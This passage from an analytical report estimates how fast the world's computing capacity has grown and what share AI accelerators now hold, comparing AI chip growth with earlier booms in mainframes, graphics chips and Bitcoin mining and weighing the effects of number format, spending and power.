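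The supercomputer dataset includes 225 systems from before 2019, which its compilers considered too few for a trend. Several large systems from 2017 and 2018 were well above the trend line for later years. Either the dataset is missing many systems from around 2019 and 2020, or these early systems remained the largest until 2021 and growth was slower for a while than the later trend suggests. The number of chips per system did not rise steadily either. China's Tianhe-2 had 48,000 accelerator chips in 2013, far more than Summit had in 2019.

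## World totals since 2007 and the share held by AI chips

Nobody has repeated the full inventory of 1986 to 2007. A few researchers made rough guesses at the world total for 2014 and 2015, but the figures that institutes regularly publish cover only servers and data centers, leaving out the PCs, phones and consoles that held nearly all general-purpose capacity in 2007. Any estimate of AI chips' share of the total therefore depends on assumptions about consumer devices, and the share is very different in 32-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

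### Guesses for 2014 and 2015

In the 2014 notes, Naik guessed that all the world's computers could perform 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOP/s (10²² to 10²⁴ operations per second) at full capacity, and that they performed about a hundredth of that. The low end is roughly what the old growth rates imply. If the inventory's total for 2007, about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second, had grown by 86% a year after that, the earlier rate for application-specific chips, it would have reached 1.5 × 10²² by 2014.

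AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* rejects Naik's range because the world could not have paid for so much hardware. In 2015, the cheapest computing, on graphics chips, cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, or $1 a year if hardware lasts three years. At that price, maintaining 10²² FLOP/s would have cost $10 trillion a year, about 13% of gross world product, and the top of the range would have cost over twelve times gross world product.

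AI Impacts then estimated capacity from spending. Very roughly, people spent $300 billion to $1.5 trillion on hardware in 2015, enough to buy 1 × 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at $3 per billion FLOP/s. Three years of such purchases add up to 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. AI Impacts cut the low end to 7.5 × 10¹⁹, partly because spending had been lower in earlier years. It then raised the low end to 2 × 10²⁰ to keep it from falling below Hilbert and López's total for 2007.

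The final range implies growth of only 0% to 25% a year since 2007. AI Impacts found such a sharp slowdown surprising and has since marked the page as out of date. The 2007 starting point may partly explain the slowdown, because the inventory probably overstates graphics capacity severalfold if one reads its instructions as FLOPs. Graphics chips make up nearly all of the 2007 total, or about 190 billion operations per second for each of the world's roughly one billion PCs. Nvidia's best gaming card of the time could do about 350 billion, and most PCs had built-in graphics that were many times slower.

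If the overstatement is tenfold, the 2007 total falls to about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. AI Impacts would then have had no reason to raise its low end, and growth from 2007 to 2015 would be anywhere from 13% to 58% a year, which is too wide a range to tell whether growth slowed.

*Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015), a report by the Semiconductor Research Corporation and the Semiconductor Industry Association, projected that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces. Like the cost objection to Naik's range, this projection is a reason to doubt that the earlier growth could continue, but it does not measure capacity.

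### Data centers and servers

Estimates for data centers alone are somewhat firmer. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that data-center computing grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, or 26% a year. It measured computing in compute instances, each roughly one program or virtual machine running on a server. Capacity probably grew faster, because faster servers let each instance do more.

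*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) uses electrical power as a stand-in for computing capacity because data-center operators hardly ever publish the FLOP/s of their hardware. It estimates that the industry uses about 45 gigawatts and that its market grows about 10% a year. If power grew as fast as the market, and energy efficiency improved by the 31% a year that Koomey found for the years after 2000, data-center capacity grew about 44% a year (1.10 × 1.31 ≈ 1.44). Both inputs are rough, but the result is well below the 61% a year in the old inventory.

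The only regular world totals come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The edition of January 2025, 中国信息通信研究院's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), covers 2023 and separates general computing from "intelligent" computing, meaning AI servers. For each kind of server:

capacity = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped in a year × average speed of that year's servers)

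This effectively assumes that every server runs for exactly six years. CAICT adds supercomputers from the TOP500 list. It leaves out PCs and phones, as the English translation of an earlier edition, *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), notes.

| World capacity, 2023 | Exaflop/s (32-bit) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 497 | 36% |
| AI servers | 875 | 63% |
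| Supercomputers | 25 | 2% |
| Total | 1,397 | |

The total grew 54% in 2023, compared with an average of 39% a year from 2016 to 2023. AI servers caused the acceleration. Their share rose by 13 percentage points, which implies that their capacity grew by over 90% while that of ordinary servers grew by about 15%. Companies bought 21% fewer servers of all kinds in 2023 than in 2022 but spent 12% more on them, because AI servers are more expensive.

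CAICT's AI figure of 875 exaflop/s depends on how it converts AI servers' speeds to 32-bit. Chip sales data indicate that the world had about 2.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. An H100's ordinary arithmetic units do 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so at that rate the whole stock would total only about 130 exaflop/s. Using half the chips' 16-bit speed instead gives 990 exaflop/s, which is much closer to CAICT's figure.

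CAICT's conversion is therefore probably close to halving the 16-bit speed. Half the 16-bit speed is also Nvidia's rating for TF32, a format that takes up 32 bits of memory but uses only 19 of them in multiplication. If AI chips were instead rated by their speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, AI's share of the 2023 total would be about 20%, not 63%.

The same edition forecasts that the world total will exceed 16,000 exaflop/s by 2030, with AI servers providing more than 90% of it. That would require growth of 42% a year from 2023, but actual growth has been much faster. At half their 16-bit speed, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 provide about 10,000 exaflop/s. If sales in 2026 reach the 33 million that recent growth implies, the AI stock alone will have passed 16,000 exaflop/s four years early. 前瞻网's *2026年全球算力规模保持高速稳定增长*, from a Chinese market-research firm, puts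 AI's share of the world total at 85% by June 2025, which is consistent with this rapid growth.

China's national figures show how much a change of number format can distort a growth rate. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) puts China's AI capacity at 90 exaflop/s at the end of 2024, out of a total computing capacity of 280 exaflop/s. 中国信息通信研究院's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025) puts AI capacity at 748 exaflop/s three months later, but it counts 16-bit operations, while official totals for earlier years counted 32-bit operations. Even if China's capacity was tripling every year, it would have grown by only about 30% in a quarter, so nearly all of the eightfold increase must come from the change of format and perhaps from wider coverage.

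More recent Chinese figures are easier to compare with each other. *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) gives the official 16-bit total as 1,590 exaflop/s at the end of 2025. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,592 exaflop/s by September 2026, up 146% in a year. This 2.46-fold annual growth is close to the world's 2.5-fold growth in AI chip sales.

The levels agree less well. China's total at the end of 2025 was about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the world's AI stock, whereas CAICT put China's share of the world's AI server capacity at 33% in 2023. American companies have bought most of the new chips since then, and export rules have kept the best ones out of China, but such a steep fall in two years suggests that the two counts also include different things.

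### AI chips' share of all computing capacity

No published estimate compares AI accelerators with all other computers, but a partial comparison is possible for 2022 or soon after. AI Impacts estimated the capacity of all the world's GPUs and TPUs at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹. The estimate is undated but mentions PaLM, Google's 2022 language model. Nvidia's AI chips could do about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second in early 2022, roughly a tenth of that total. That share is probably too high, because the Nvidia figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while gaming cards are usually rated for 32-bit arithmetic.

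The table below gives new, rough estimates for the end of 2025. The AI row starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents in the chip sales data. The estimate for ordinary servers assumes that CAICT's figure of 497 exaflop/s grew by 15% a year. The numbers and speeds of consumer devices are round assumptions, informed by the ratings of common models. For example, a PlayStation 5 does about 10 trillion 32-bit operations per second, while the original Nintendo Switch does about 0.4 trillion. Nvidia's RTX 3060, a popular mid-range graphics card, does about 13 trillion 32-bit operations per second and 100 trillion 8-bit ones.

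| Devices in use, end of 2025 | Number | 32-bit speed each (trillion/s) | 32-bit total (10²¹/s) | 8-bit speed each (trillion/s) | 8-bit total (10²¹/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 5 billion | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| PCs, without graphics cards | 1.5 billion | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Consumer graphics cards | 300 million | 10 | 3.0 | 80 | 24 |
| Game consoles | 250 million | 5 | 1.3 | 20 | 5 |
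| Ordinary servers | 75 million | 9 | 0.7 | 40 | 3 |
| AI accelerators | 20 million H100e | 50 | 1.0 | 2,000 | 40 |
| **AI share** | | | **10%** | | **38%** |

The 32-bit speed in the AI row is below the H100's 67 trillion operations per second because newer chips devote little extra space to 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents but does only about 20% more 32-bit operations per second than an H100, and Google's TPUs are designed for shorter number formats.

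If the total for all other devices is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, AI's share ranges from 5% to 18% in 32-bit arithmetic and from 23% to 55% in 8-bit arithmetic. The AI row is more certain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for most individual estimates span a factor of about two, but errors for different chips partly cancel, and the figures disclosed by Nvidia are within 7% of its row.

A reader's estimate in a comment on the AI Impacts page provides an outside check on the 32-bit column. The reader assumed 4 billion personal computers, including phones, at 3 trillion FLOP/s each, but mistook a trillion for a billion and got a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The corrected total for late 2021 is 1.2 × 10²², somewhat more than the table's 9 × 10²¹ for everything except AI chips four years later. The assumed 3 trillion FLOP/s is too high for most phones, which would help explain the gap.

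Number format matters this much because AI chips gain far more speed from shorter numbers than other processors do. Going from 32 to 8 bits makes the world's AI chips 40 times as fast and the rest of its computers about seven times as fast. Counting TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic, as CAICT may in effect do, would raise AI's share in the 32-bit column from 10% to about half.

The first column is the better guide to how much of the world's capacity for games and many scientific simulations sits in AI chips, because that work needs 32-bit numbers. The 8-bit column is more useful for judging who could run neural networks, though it probably overstates what phones could contribute. Much of their 8-bit speed comes from small neural processors that handle tasks such as improving photos and otherwise sit idle, and a large language model would not fit in a phone's memory.

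AI's share of the computing actually done is very likely well above its share of capacity. If people use 8% of the capacity of other devices, which is within the range Hilbert and López found, and companies get 30% of peak speed from AI chips, AI's share of operations performed would be about 29% in 32-bit arithmetic and 69% in 8-bit. These percentages are illustrative, since real workloads mix formats.

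### Whether the world total has sped up

The world total has grown more slowly on average since 2007 than it did before. The table above adds up to 1.0 × 10²² 32-bit operations per second at the end of 2025, or 1.06 × 10²³ 8-bit operations per second. The annual growth rate since 2007 depends on which of these totals one compares with the 2007 total and whether one accepts the inventory's figure for graphics chips.

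| Annual growth of the world total | 1986–2007 | 2007–2025, 32-bit | 2007–2025, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory as published | 81% | 24% | 42% |
| Graphics chips cut tenfold in 2007 | 65% | 40% | 59% |

In every row, the growth rate for the later period is lower than the rate for the earlier period. The 8-bit column overstates growth because it counts the switch to shorter numbers as added capacity, though the switch made no difference to most programs. Doubling or halving the estimate for 2025 would change these rates by only about four to seven percentage points.

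Sales of consumer devices give reason to expect a slowdown. Yearly PC sales peaked around 2011 and smartphone sales around 2016. Once most people who want a device have one, capacity grows mainly through replacement, so its growth depends on how quickly new models improve. Coyle and Hampton found that gains in performance per dollar were also slowing.

Since 2022, however, growth in the total has probably been speeding up again. The estimate of how much assumes that the 8-bit capacity of everything except AI chips has been growing by 25% a year. That rate is between the 15% that CAICT's figures imply for ordinary servers in 2023 and the 27.7% a year that market-research company IDC's *2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2026) forecasts for general computing in China from 2025 to 2030. The AI stock comes from the chip sales data, including Nvidia chips sold before 2022. The last row assumes that the stock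 reaches 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

| End of year | AI chips (10²² 8-bit operations/s) | Everything else | Total | Growth of total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.14 | 3.4 | 3.5 | – | 4% |
| 2023 | 0.40 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 31% | 9% |
| 2024 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 45% | 21% |
| 2025 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 10.7 | 59% | 38% |
| 2026 (projected) | 10 | 8.3 | 18.3 | 71% | 55% |

The total speeds up even though the AI stock itself grew fastest in 2024. Its growth factor is an average of the factors for AI chips and for everything else, weighted by their shares at the start of the year:

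growth factor of total = AI share × AI growth factor + (1 − AI share) × growth factor of the rest

A near-tripling in the number of AI chips added little to the world's total capacity when they made up 4% of it. Their growth later slowed but had a larger effect on the total because their share had risen, reaching 38% by the start of 2026. Assuming a different constant growth rate for other devices would raise or lower the growth figures, but they would still trend upward. If other devices had grown by 10% a year, the total would have grown by 15% in 2023 and 44% in 2025. At 40% a year, it would have grown by 48% and 74%.

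AI chips make up about a tenth of the world's capacity for 32-bit arithmetic, and the newest ones add little to it, so that total grew by only about 30% in 2025. The acceleration is therefore largely in low-precision arithmetic. Most existing software, from spreadsheets to weather models, could use only a small part of this added capacity.

Between 2000 and 2007, consumer graphics chips kept the combined total accelerating while growth in general-purpose capacity fell. AI accelerators now have the same effect, while growth in the rest of the total has slowed. Measured in 8-bit arithmetic, they provided about two-thirds of the capacity the world added in 2025. Consumer graphics cards no longer determine how fast the total grows, but they still make up about 23% of it, more than PCs and consoles combined.

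The buyers are very different, however. Graphics chips spread because tens of millions of households bought PCs and consoles for games, and each household paid perhaps a few hundred dollars for the graphics. AI accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and five American companies own most of them. Growth in the world total therefore now depends on the investment plans of a few companies, which can change much faster than household habits.

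If AI capacity grows 2.5-fold in 2027 and all other capacity grows by 25%, the 8-bit total will grow by 94% that year. The AI boom would then return growth in the world's computing capacity to roughly its rate at the height of the graphics-chip boom, from 2000 to 2007, when the inventory's combined total grew by 95% a year from a much smaller base.

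## The growth rates on a common footing

The table states the main growth rates in the same form. Each growth factor is an annual average over the period shown.

| Series | Period | What it counts | Growth factor | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | since 1975 | Transistors on one chip | 1.41 | 24 |
| Personal computers | 1975–2009 | Speed of one machine | 1.59 | 18 |
| Computing per dollar | 1980–2006 | Operations that a dollar buys | 1.90 | 13 |
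| IBM mainframes | 1955–1962 | Stock | 2.1–2.6 | 9–11 |
| General-purpose computers | 1986–2007 | Stock | 1.61 | 17 |
| Application-specific computers | 1986–2007 | Stock | 1.86 | 13 |
| Both groups combined | 2000–2007 | Stock | 1.95 | 12 |
| TOP500 | 1993–2013 | Speed of 500 machines | 1.84 | 14 |
| TOP500 | 2013–2026 | Speed of 500 machines | 1.40 | 25 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | Speed of one system | 2.5 | 9 |
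| Nvidia's AI chips | 2019–2024 | Stock | 2.3 | 10 |
| All AI chips | 2022–2025 | Stock | 3.1 | 7 |
| All AI chips | 2022–2025 | Additions | 3.3 | 7 |
| All AI chips | since 2024 | Additions | 2.5 | 9 |

The figure for personal computers is from Our World in Data. Only the growth rate for IBM's mainframes comes close to those in the AI rows, and that estimate is rough.

Additions of AI capacity double 1.3 times a year, about twice as often as the capacity of general-purpose computers did, at 0.7 times a year. The equivalent annual growth rates, 150% and 61%, make the gap look wider because the first is two and a half times the second. Additions of AI capacity are also doubling 1.4 times as often as the combined total did in 2000–2007.

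The rows still differ in coverage, time period, number format and cost. Correcting for these differences one at a time shows how much of AI's lead depends on each.

### A part and the whole

Any category that goes from near zero to a noticeable share of a total must have grown faster than the total. A higher growth rate for AI chips than for all computers therefore shows that AI chips are gaining share, but it is weak evidence of whether computing as a whole is growing unusually fast.

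Suppose AI chips hold 1% of the world's computing capacity and triple every year, while everything else grows 1.5-fold. The ratio of AI capacity to the rest starts at 1/99 and doubles each year, because 3 / 1.5 = 2. After t years:

ratio of AI to the rest = 2^t / 99

The ratio is 64/99 after six years and 128/99 after seven, so AI chips pass half of the total in the seventh year.

| Years elapsed | AI share | Growth factor of the total over the next year |
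|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4% | 1.56 |
| 4 | 14% | 1.71 |
| 6 | 39% | 2.09 |
| 8 | 72% | 2.58 |
| 10 | 91% | 2.87 |

In this example, annual growth of the total rises from about 1.5-fold towards threefold, even though neither of the two growth rates changes. For the first few years, AI chips have little noticeable effect on the total, although someone who looked only at AI chips would think that computing had been transformed. Over the decade, the total grows 1.9-fold a year on average.

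The historical average of 61% for general-purpose computers also mixes slow-growing calculators with machines that grew much faster than 61%. People single out AI chips because they are growing quickly, and a similar search in any earlier decade would also have found a category growing much faster than average. A fair comparison would therefore be between AI chips and other young categories.

Bitcoin mining is one such category. Miners compete by guessing answers to a numerical puzzle, and since 2013 they have used chips that can do nothing else. Their combined speed rose from roughly 10¹⁶ guesses a second at the start of 2014 to 1.7 × 10²⁰ at the start of 2022. It grew 3.4-fold a year for eight years, which is both faster and longer than the AI compute stock has grown. Mining chips are much simpler than AI accelerators, and a guess isn't comparable to a FLOP, but the example shows that the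 total capacity of a new kind of chip can grow this quickly when buyers expect to make money from it.

### Graphics chips as the baseline

AI accelerators descend from graphics chips, which the old inventory classifies as application-specific. Replacing the 61% baseline with the 86% for application-specific computers, or with the 95% for the combined total after 2000, closes much of the gap. But both figures are totals that also include microcontrollers and signal processors.

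The inventory has enough detail to put a floor under the growth of graphics chips alone. In 1993, microcontrollers still held most of the capacity that Hilbert and López counted and general-purpose computers another 20%, which leaves less than 30% for graphics chips, or under 6.8 × 10¹⁵ instructions per second. By 2007, graphics chips made up nearly all of a total of 1.96 × 10²⁰. If "nearly all" means 90%, their capacity grew at least 26,000-fold in fourteen years:

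26,000^(1/14) ≈ 2.07

If they held only a tenth of the total in 1993, the factor is 2.24. The doubtful conversion from FLOP/s to MIPS doesn't affect this result, as long as Hilbert and López applied the same conversion throughout.

The total capacity of the AI chip's direct ancestor at least doubled every year for fourteen years, and households paid for most of it. This seems the best single baseline for AI, since it tracks the same kind of chip through its early growth. Compared with this baseline, additions of AI capacity are doubling about 1.2 times as often, and total AI capacity about 1.5 times as often. AI capacity is still growing faster, but by much less than the usual comparison with 58% growth suggests.

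### Short booms and long averages

A 21-year average includes lulls, but the sales data for AI chips cover only four years, starting just before a buying rush. With so short a record, the growth rate depends heavily on which years are chosen. Additions to computing capacity in Epoch AI's data jumped sixfold in 2023 and have grown much more slowly since. Nvidia's revenue growth has slowed similarly. According to the accounts Epoch AI compiled, Nvidia's compute revenue rose 3.4-fold in one fiscal year and 2.6-fold in the next, then ran about 45% above that second year's average in the first nine months of the following year.

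The inventory's totals are seven years apart, so this comparison also covers seven years. At the end of 2018, Nvidia's AI chips had a capacity of about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had supplied a little over 60% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, or about 1.2 × 10²² operations per second. Capacity therefore grew about 2.4-fold a year. The 2018 figure is uncertain, but doubling it would lower the growth rate only to 2.2-fold a year.

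| Stretch of about seven years | Growth factor |
|---|---|
| IBM mainframes, 1955–1962 | 2.1–2.6 |
| General-purpose computers, 1993–2000 | 1.82 |
| All computers in the inventory, 2000–2007 | 1.95 |
| Nvidia's AI chips, 2018–2025 | 2.2–2.4 |

Over equal periods, the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has grown faster than every total in the inventory, including the one that graphics chips dominated, but not clearly faster than that of early mainframes.

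Start dates also affect the growth figures for single machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* contrasts the 2.5-fold annual growth of leading AI systems with the 1.45-fold annual growth that a separate analysis found for the fastest machine on the TOP500 between 1994 and 2023. The first figure covers the 16-bit performance of the top ten systems over six years, while the second covers the 64-bit performance of the single fastest system over three decades. Growth is slower when only the fastest AI system is counted. xAI's Colossus was over 50 times as fast in March 2025 as Summit was at the start of 2019, which is growth of about 1.9-fold a year. The trend line for the top ten is steeper because Summit was far ahead of most other systems of its time.

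The leading AI systems owned by governments and universities also grew 1.9-fold a year, close to the TOP500's pace in its first two decades (1.84-fold). Those owned by companies grew 2.7-fold a year. Public and private buyers had access to many of the same chips, so most of the difference presumably comes from how much each was willing to spend.

The years just before the AI boom are a poor baseline because their growth rate is too uncertain. AI Impacts (2016) estimated growth of 0–25% a year for 2007 to 2015, and almost anything would look exceptional compared with that.

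### Growth at a fixed number format

H100-equivalents already use a fixed 8-bit number format. Counting 16-bit operations instead would not change Nvidia's growth rate, because every Nvidia chip in the sales data can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

Using 32-bit arithmetic changes the comparison. The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales in the third quarter of each year, with a 32-bit row added. That row uses Nvidia's ratings for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which are about 20 trillion operations per second for the A100, 67 trillion for the H100, 44 trillion for the H20 and 80 trillion for Blackwell chips.

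| Nvidia's AI chips sold, third quarter | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (thousands) | 221 | 400 | 1,066 | 1,032 | 1.7 |
| 8-bit or 16-bit capacity (thousand H100s) | 74 | 343 | 832 | 2,373 | 3.2 |
| 32-bit capacity (thousand H100s) | 69 | 341 | 972 | 1,204 | 2.6 |
| Spending ($ billion) | 2.7 | 9.2 | 23 | 39 | 2.4 |
| Maximum power of the chips (megawatts) | 90 | 255 | 664 | 1,270 | 2.4 |

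The 32-bit capacity that Nvidia sold grew 2.6-fold a year over the three years. Measured in doublings, that is 83% of the growth in 8-bit capacity. Almost all of the gap arose between 2024 and 2025, when Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips. In that year 8-bit capacity grew 2.9-fold and 32-bit capacity only 1.2-fold, because nearly all of the Blackwell generation's improvement was in shorter number formats. AI capacity measured in 32-bit terms grew exceptionally fast until 2024, but has since grown more slowly than the pace of Moore's law.

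The 8-bit row is the better measure of what the chips can do for AI, because developers don't train or run large models in 32-bit arithmetic. It may even understate the growth, since it counts the 8-bit speed of 2022's chips, which few developers were using at the time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* chose 16-bit performance for its main trend partly for this reason. If everyone had moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic between 2022 and 2025, usable speed would have doubled on top of the hardware growth, raising an annual growth factor of 3.2 to about 4.0. The 32-bit row is better for comparing AI chips with the graphics chips of 2000–2007, whose makers sold them for 32-bit work.

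The older figures also need a correction, but upward. Many computers of 1986 had 8-bit or 16-bit processors, and by 2007 most had 32-bit ones. A longer word lets a processor do in one instruction what used to take two or more, but a count of instructions misses this gain. Benchmarks capture some of it, since a program that needs fewer instructions finishes sooner. If the inventory missed all of it, and the typical word length rose fourfold, the growth factor for general-purpose computers would rise from 1.61 to 1.72. This is the upper limit for a fourfold increase in word length, and it narrows AI's lead only a little.

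### The money and power behind each doubling

Growth rates also don't show how much a doubling costs. In 2023, buyers paid about $25,000 per H100-equivalent, so taking the AI compute stock from one million to two million cost about $25 billion in chips. In 2025 they paid about $15,000, and going from 10 million to 20 million cost about $150 billion. The second doubling started 3.3 doublings after the first, so the cost of a doubling grew by a factor of about 1.7 each time, on average.

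If the price of computing stayed constant, each doubling of capacity would cost twice as much as the last. If the price halved in the time capacity took to double, every doubling would cost the same. In Nordhaus's figures for 1980 to 2006, personal computing was close to the second case, because a dollar bought 90% more computing each year and capacity doubled roughly every 12 to 17 months. AI is much closer to the first case, because chip performance per dollar improves more slowly and capacity doubles sooner. Based on Nvidia's sales, increased spending accounts for 77% of the growth in 8-bit computing capacity between 2022 and 2025.

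Power follows the same pattern, most clearly in supercomputers. Between 2013 and 2026, the TOP500's leading machine became 65 times as fast on 2.4 times the power. The leading AI system made a similar gain in speed between 2019 and 2025, but its power draw rose 23-fold, from 13 to about 300 megawatts, and its hardware cost rose from about $200 million to $7 billion. The TOP500's gain took more than twice as long, which allowed most of it to come from better chips.

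However, higher spending has driven growth in computing before. Between 1955 and 1962, the total rent on IBM's computers rose about 65% a year and computing per dollar about 55%. For AI, the large cloud companies' capital spending has grown about 70% a year and performance per dollar 49%. The AI build-out closely resembles the first mainframe boom, both in its speed and in how much of the growth came from higher spending and how much from more computing per dollar.

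AI computing accounts for a much larger share of the economy than IBM's computers did in 1962. The rent on all of IBM's computers that year was about 0.1% of American GDP. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which is about 3% of American GDP and almost 1% of gross world product. American GDP is a reasonable basis for comparison because 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The AI figure includes buildings and power equipment, which the IBM rents did not, but this could hardly explain a thirtyfold difference.

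AI spending is less unusual when compared with spending on all computers. Grace estimated that the world's computing hardware cost 0.3–1.9% of world GDP per year in 2015. In only a few years, AI spending has therefore reached about the same share of world GDP as spending on all computing hardware a decade earlier.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated that the AI chips sold by late 2025 could draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, not counting the rest of the data center. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026. Bitcoin miners were already drawing roughly 10 gigawatts by 2022, so AI's power use of a year or so ago has a precedent, but its current power use probably doesn't.

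This scale limits how long the growth can last. If AI capital spending kept growing 1.7-fold a year from $1 trillion, it would exceed today's gross world product within nine years. The mainframe boom slowed down even though spending was nowhere near that limit. AI capacity would keep growing even if spending levelled off, because each year's money would buy more computing than the last. For example, if makers sold 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the total stock to 53 million, and spending then stayed flat while performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028. Growth would then settle towards 1.49-fold a year, somewhat below the historical average for general-purpose computers.

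### Exceptional, or fast with precedents

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* comes closest to arguing directly that AI's growth departs from the historical trend. It attributes the gap between AI systems and traditional supercomputers to specialized AI chips and faster growth in investment, and describes a cycle in which better models attract users and money, and the money pays for larger systems. Epoch AI's essay on the frontier labs argues that once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, keeping up their fourfold yearly growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, which would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

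The best evidence on this side is the combination of growth and size. Small industries often double every year, but it is hard to find an earlier computing boom that did so with annual spending of hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That was almost 40% of all growth, and more than investment in information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom. The estimate somewhat overstates AI's contribution, because much of the equipment is imported and imports do not add to GDP. Still, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the large cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and few industries of that size have expanded so quickly.

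AI capacity has also grown this fast even though computing per dollar is improving more slowly than it did in the 1980s and 1990s. If growth had depended on technology alone, it should have been slower in the 2020s than in those decades.

The case that AI's growth has precedents has no single advocate, and its evidence comes mostly from people who were counting computers long before the AI boom. Some of them were already startled by the growth they saw. When Hilbert and López published their 58% growth rate for the world's computing, Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium called the flood of information "a long-term tsunami". Comparing AI with other kinds of computing when they were new gives stronger evidence. Early mainframes may have grown as fast as AI chips, graphics chips grew almost as fast for twice as long, and Bitcoin mining grew faster. Like AI, each of these started small, served a new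 use and drew in buyers who had not previously bought much computing.

An advocate of this view can also point to the slowdown since 2023. The mainframe boom was followed by growth of about 74% a year, which was still rapid but no longer remarkable. The AI data so far do not rule out a similar course.

Moore's law is a poor benchmark for AI's growth because the world's general-purpose computing capacity was already growing faster than that long before the AI boom. AI computing capacity is also growing faster than the historical rates of 58% or 61%, but this is much weaker evidence than it appears because it compares a young category with a total made up mostly of mature ones. The claim that AI is growing faster than any earlier kind of computing does not hold.

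Two comparisons hold up better, one of capacity and one of spending. Over periods of equal length, and in the short number formats that neural networks use, AI capacity has grown faster than any world total in the inventory. The margin over the fastest-growing total is moderate (2.2–2.4 against 1.95), and it would reverse for the latest year if one counted only 32-bit arithmetic. The comparison of spending growth at this scale doesn't depend on number formats, on the choice between stock and additions, or on how one converts MIPS to FLOP/s. Mainframe customers increased their spending about as fast, but from a base that was tiny relative to the economy, and the graphics-chip boom relied much more on cheaper computing. The strongest case that AI's growth is exceptional therefore rests much more on investment than on how quickly computing capacity can double.

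## Chip and memory production moved to AI

Some of the growth in AI computing capacity may have displaced other computing. Owners could switch existing machines to AI, as some did with graphics cards they had bought to mine cryptocurrency. Factories could make chips and memory for AI instead of for phones and PCs. Companies could also divert money and electricity from other computing to AI.

All three depend on what people would have built without AI. Suppose Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, gives a production line to Nvidia. Phone makers lose out only if, without AI, TSMC would still have built that line and sold them its output. Nobody can observe a world without AI, so the evidence is indirect.

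Very little of AI's growth came from existing machines. At the end of 2025, chips sold in the previous two years made up about 90% of the AI compute stock, and chips sold before 2023 made up less than 4%. The stock estimates also exclude gaming cards, so moving a card from cryptocurrency mining to AI would not raise them.

### Advanced wafers and packaging

Factories make chips on wafers, thin silicon discs usually 300 millimeters across, as the think tank IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. A wafer holds dozens of large AI chips or hundreds of phone chips, which the factory cuts apart at the end. The most advanced production processes have names such as 5 nm and 3 nm, which are now just labels for successive generations, each fitting more transistors into the same area. Factories use these processes to make chips for AI, high-end phones and new PCs, so the designers of these chips compete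 for the same production lines.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of chip components goes to the four largest American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It estimates the supply of logic wafers, which carry processors, from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the market. SemiAnalysis's quarterly counts of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 are 4–12% lower than Epoch AI's estimates.

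| Input | World supply, 2024 | World supply, 2025 | Growth | AI share, 2024 | AI share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3–5 nm) | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 53% | 7% | 10% |
| Advanced packaging wafers | 350,000 | 640,000 | 84% | over 80% | 87% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $18 billion | $35 billion | 94% | 66% | 90% |

The packaging totals in the table follow from Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's wafers and market share. For logic, Epoch AI has also published a different share for 2025, 12%. The difference is largely due to its assumption of a longer delay between making a wafer and selling the finished chip.

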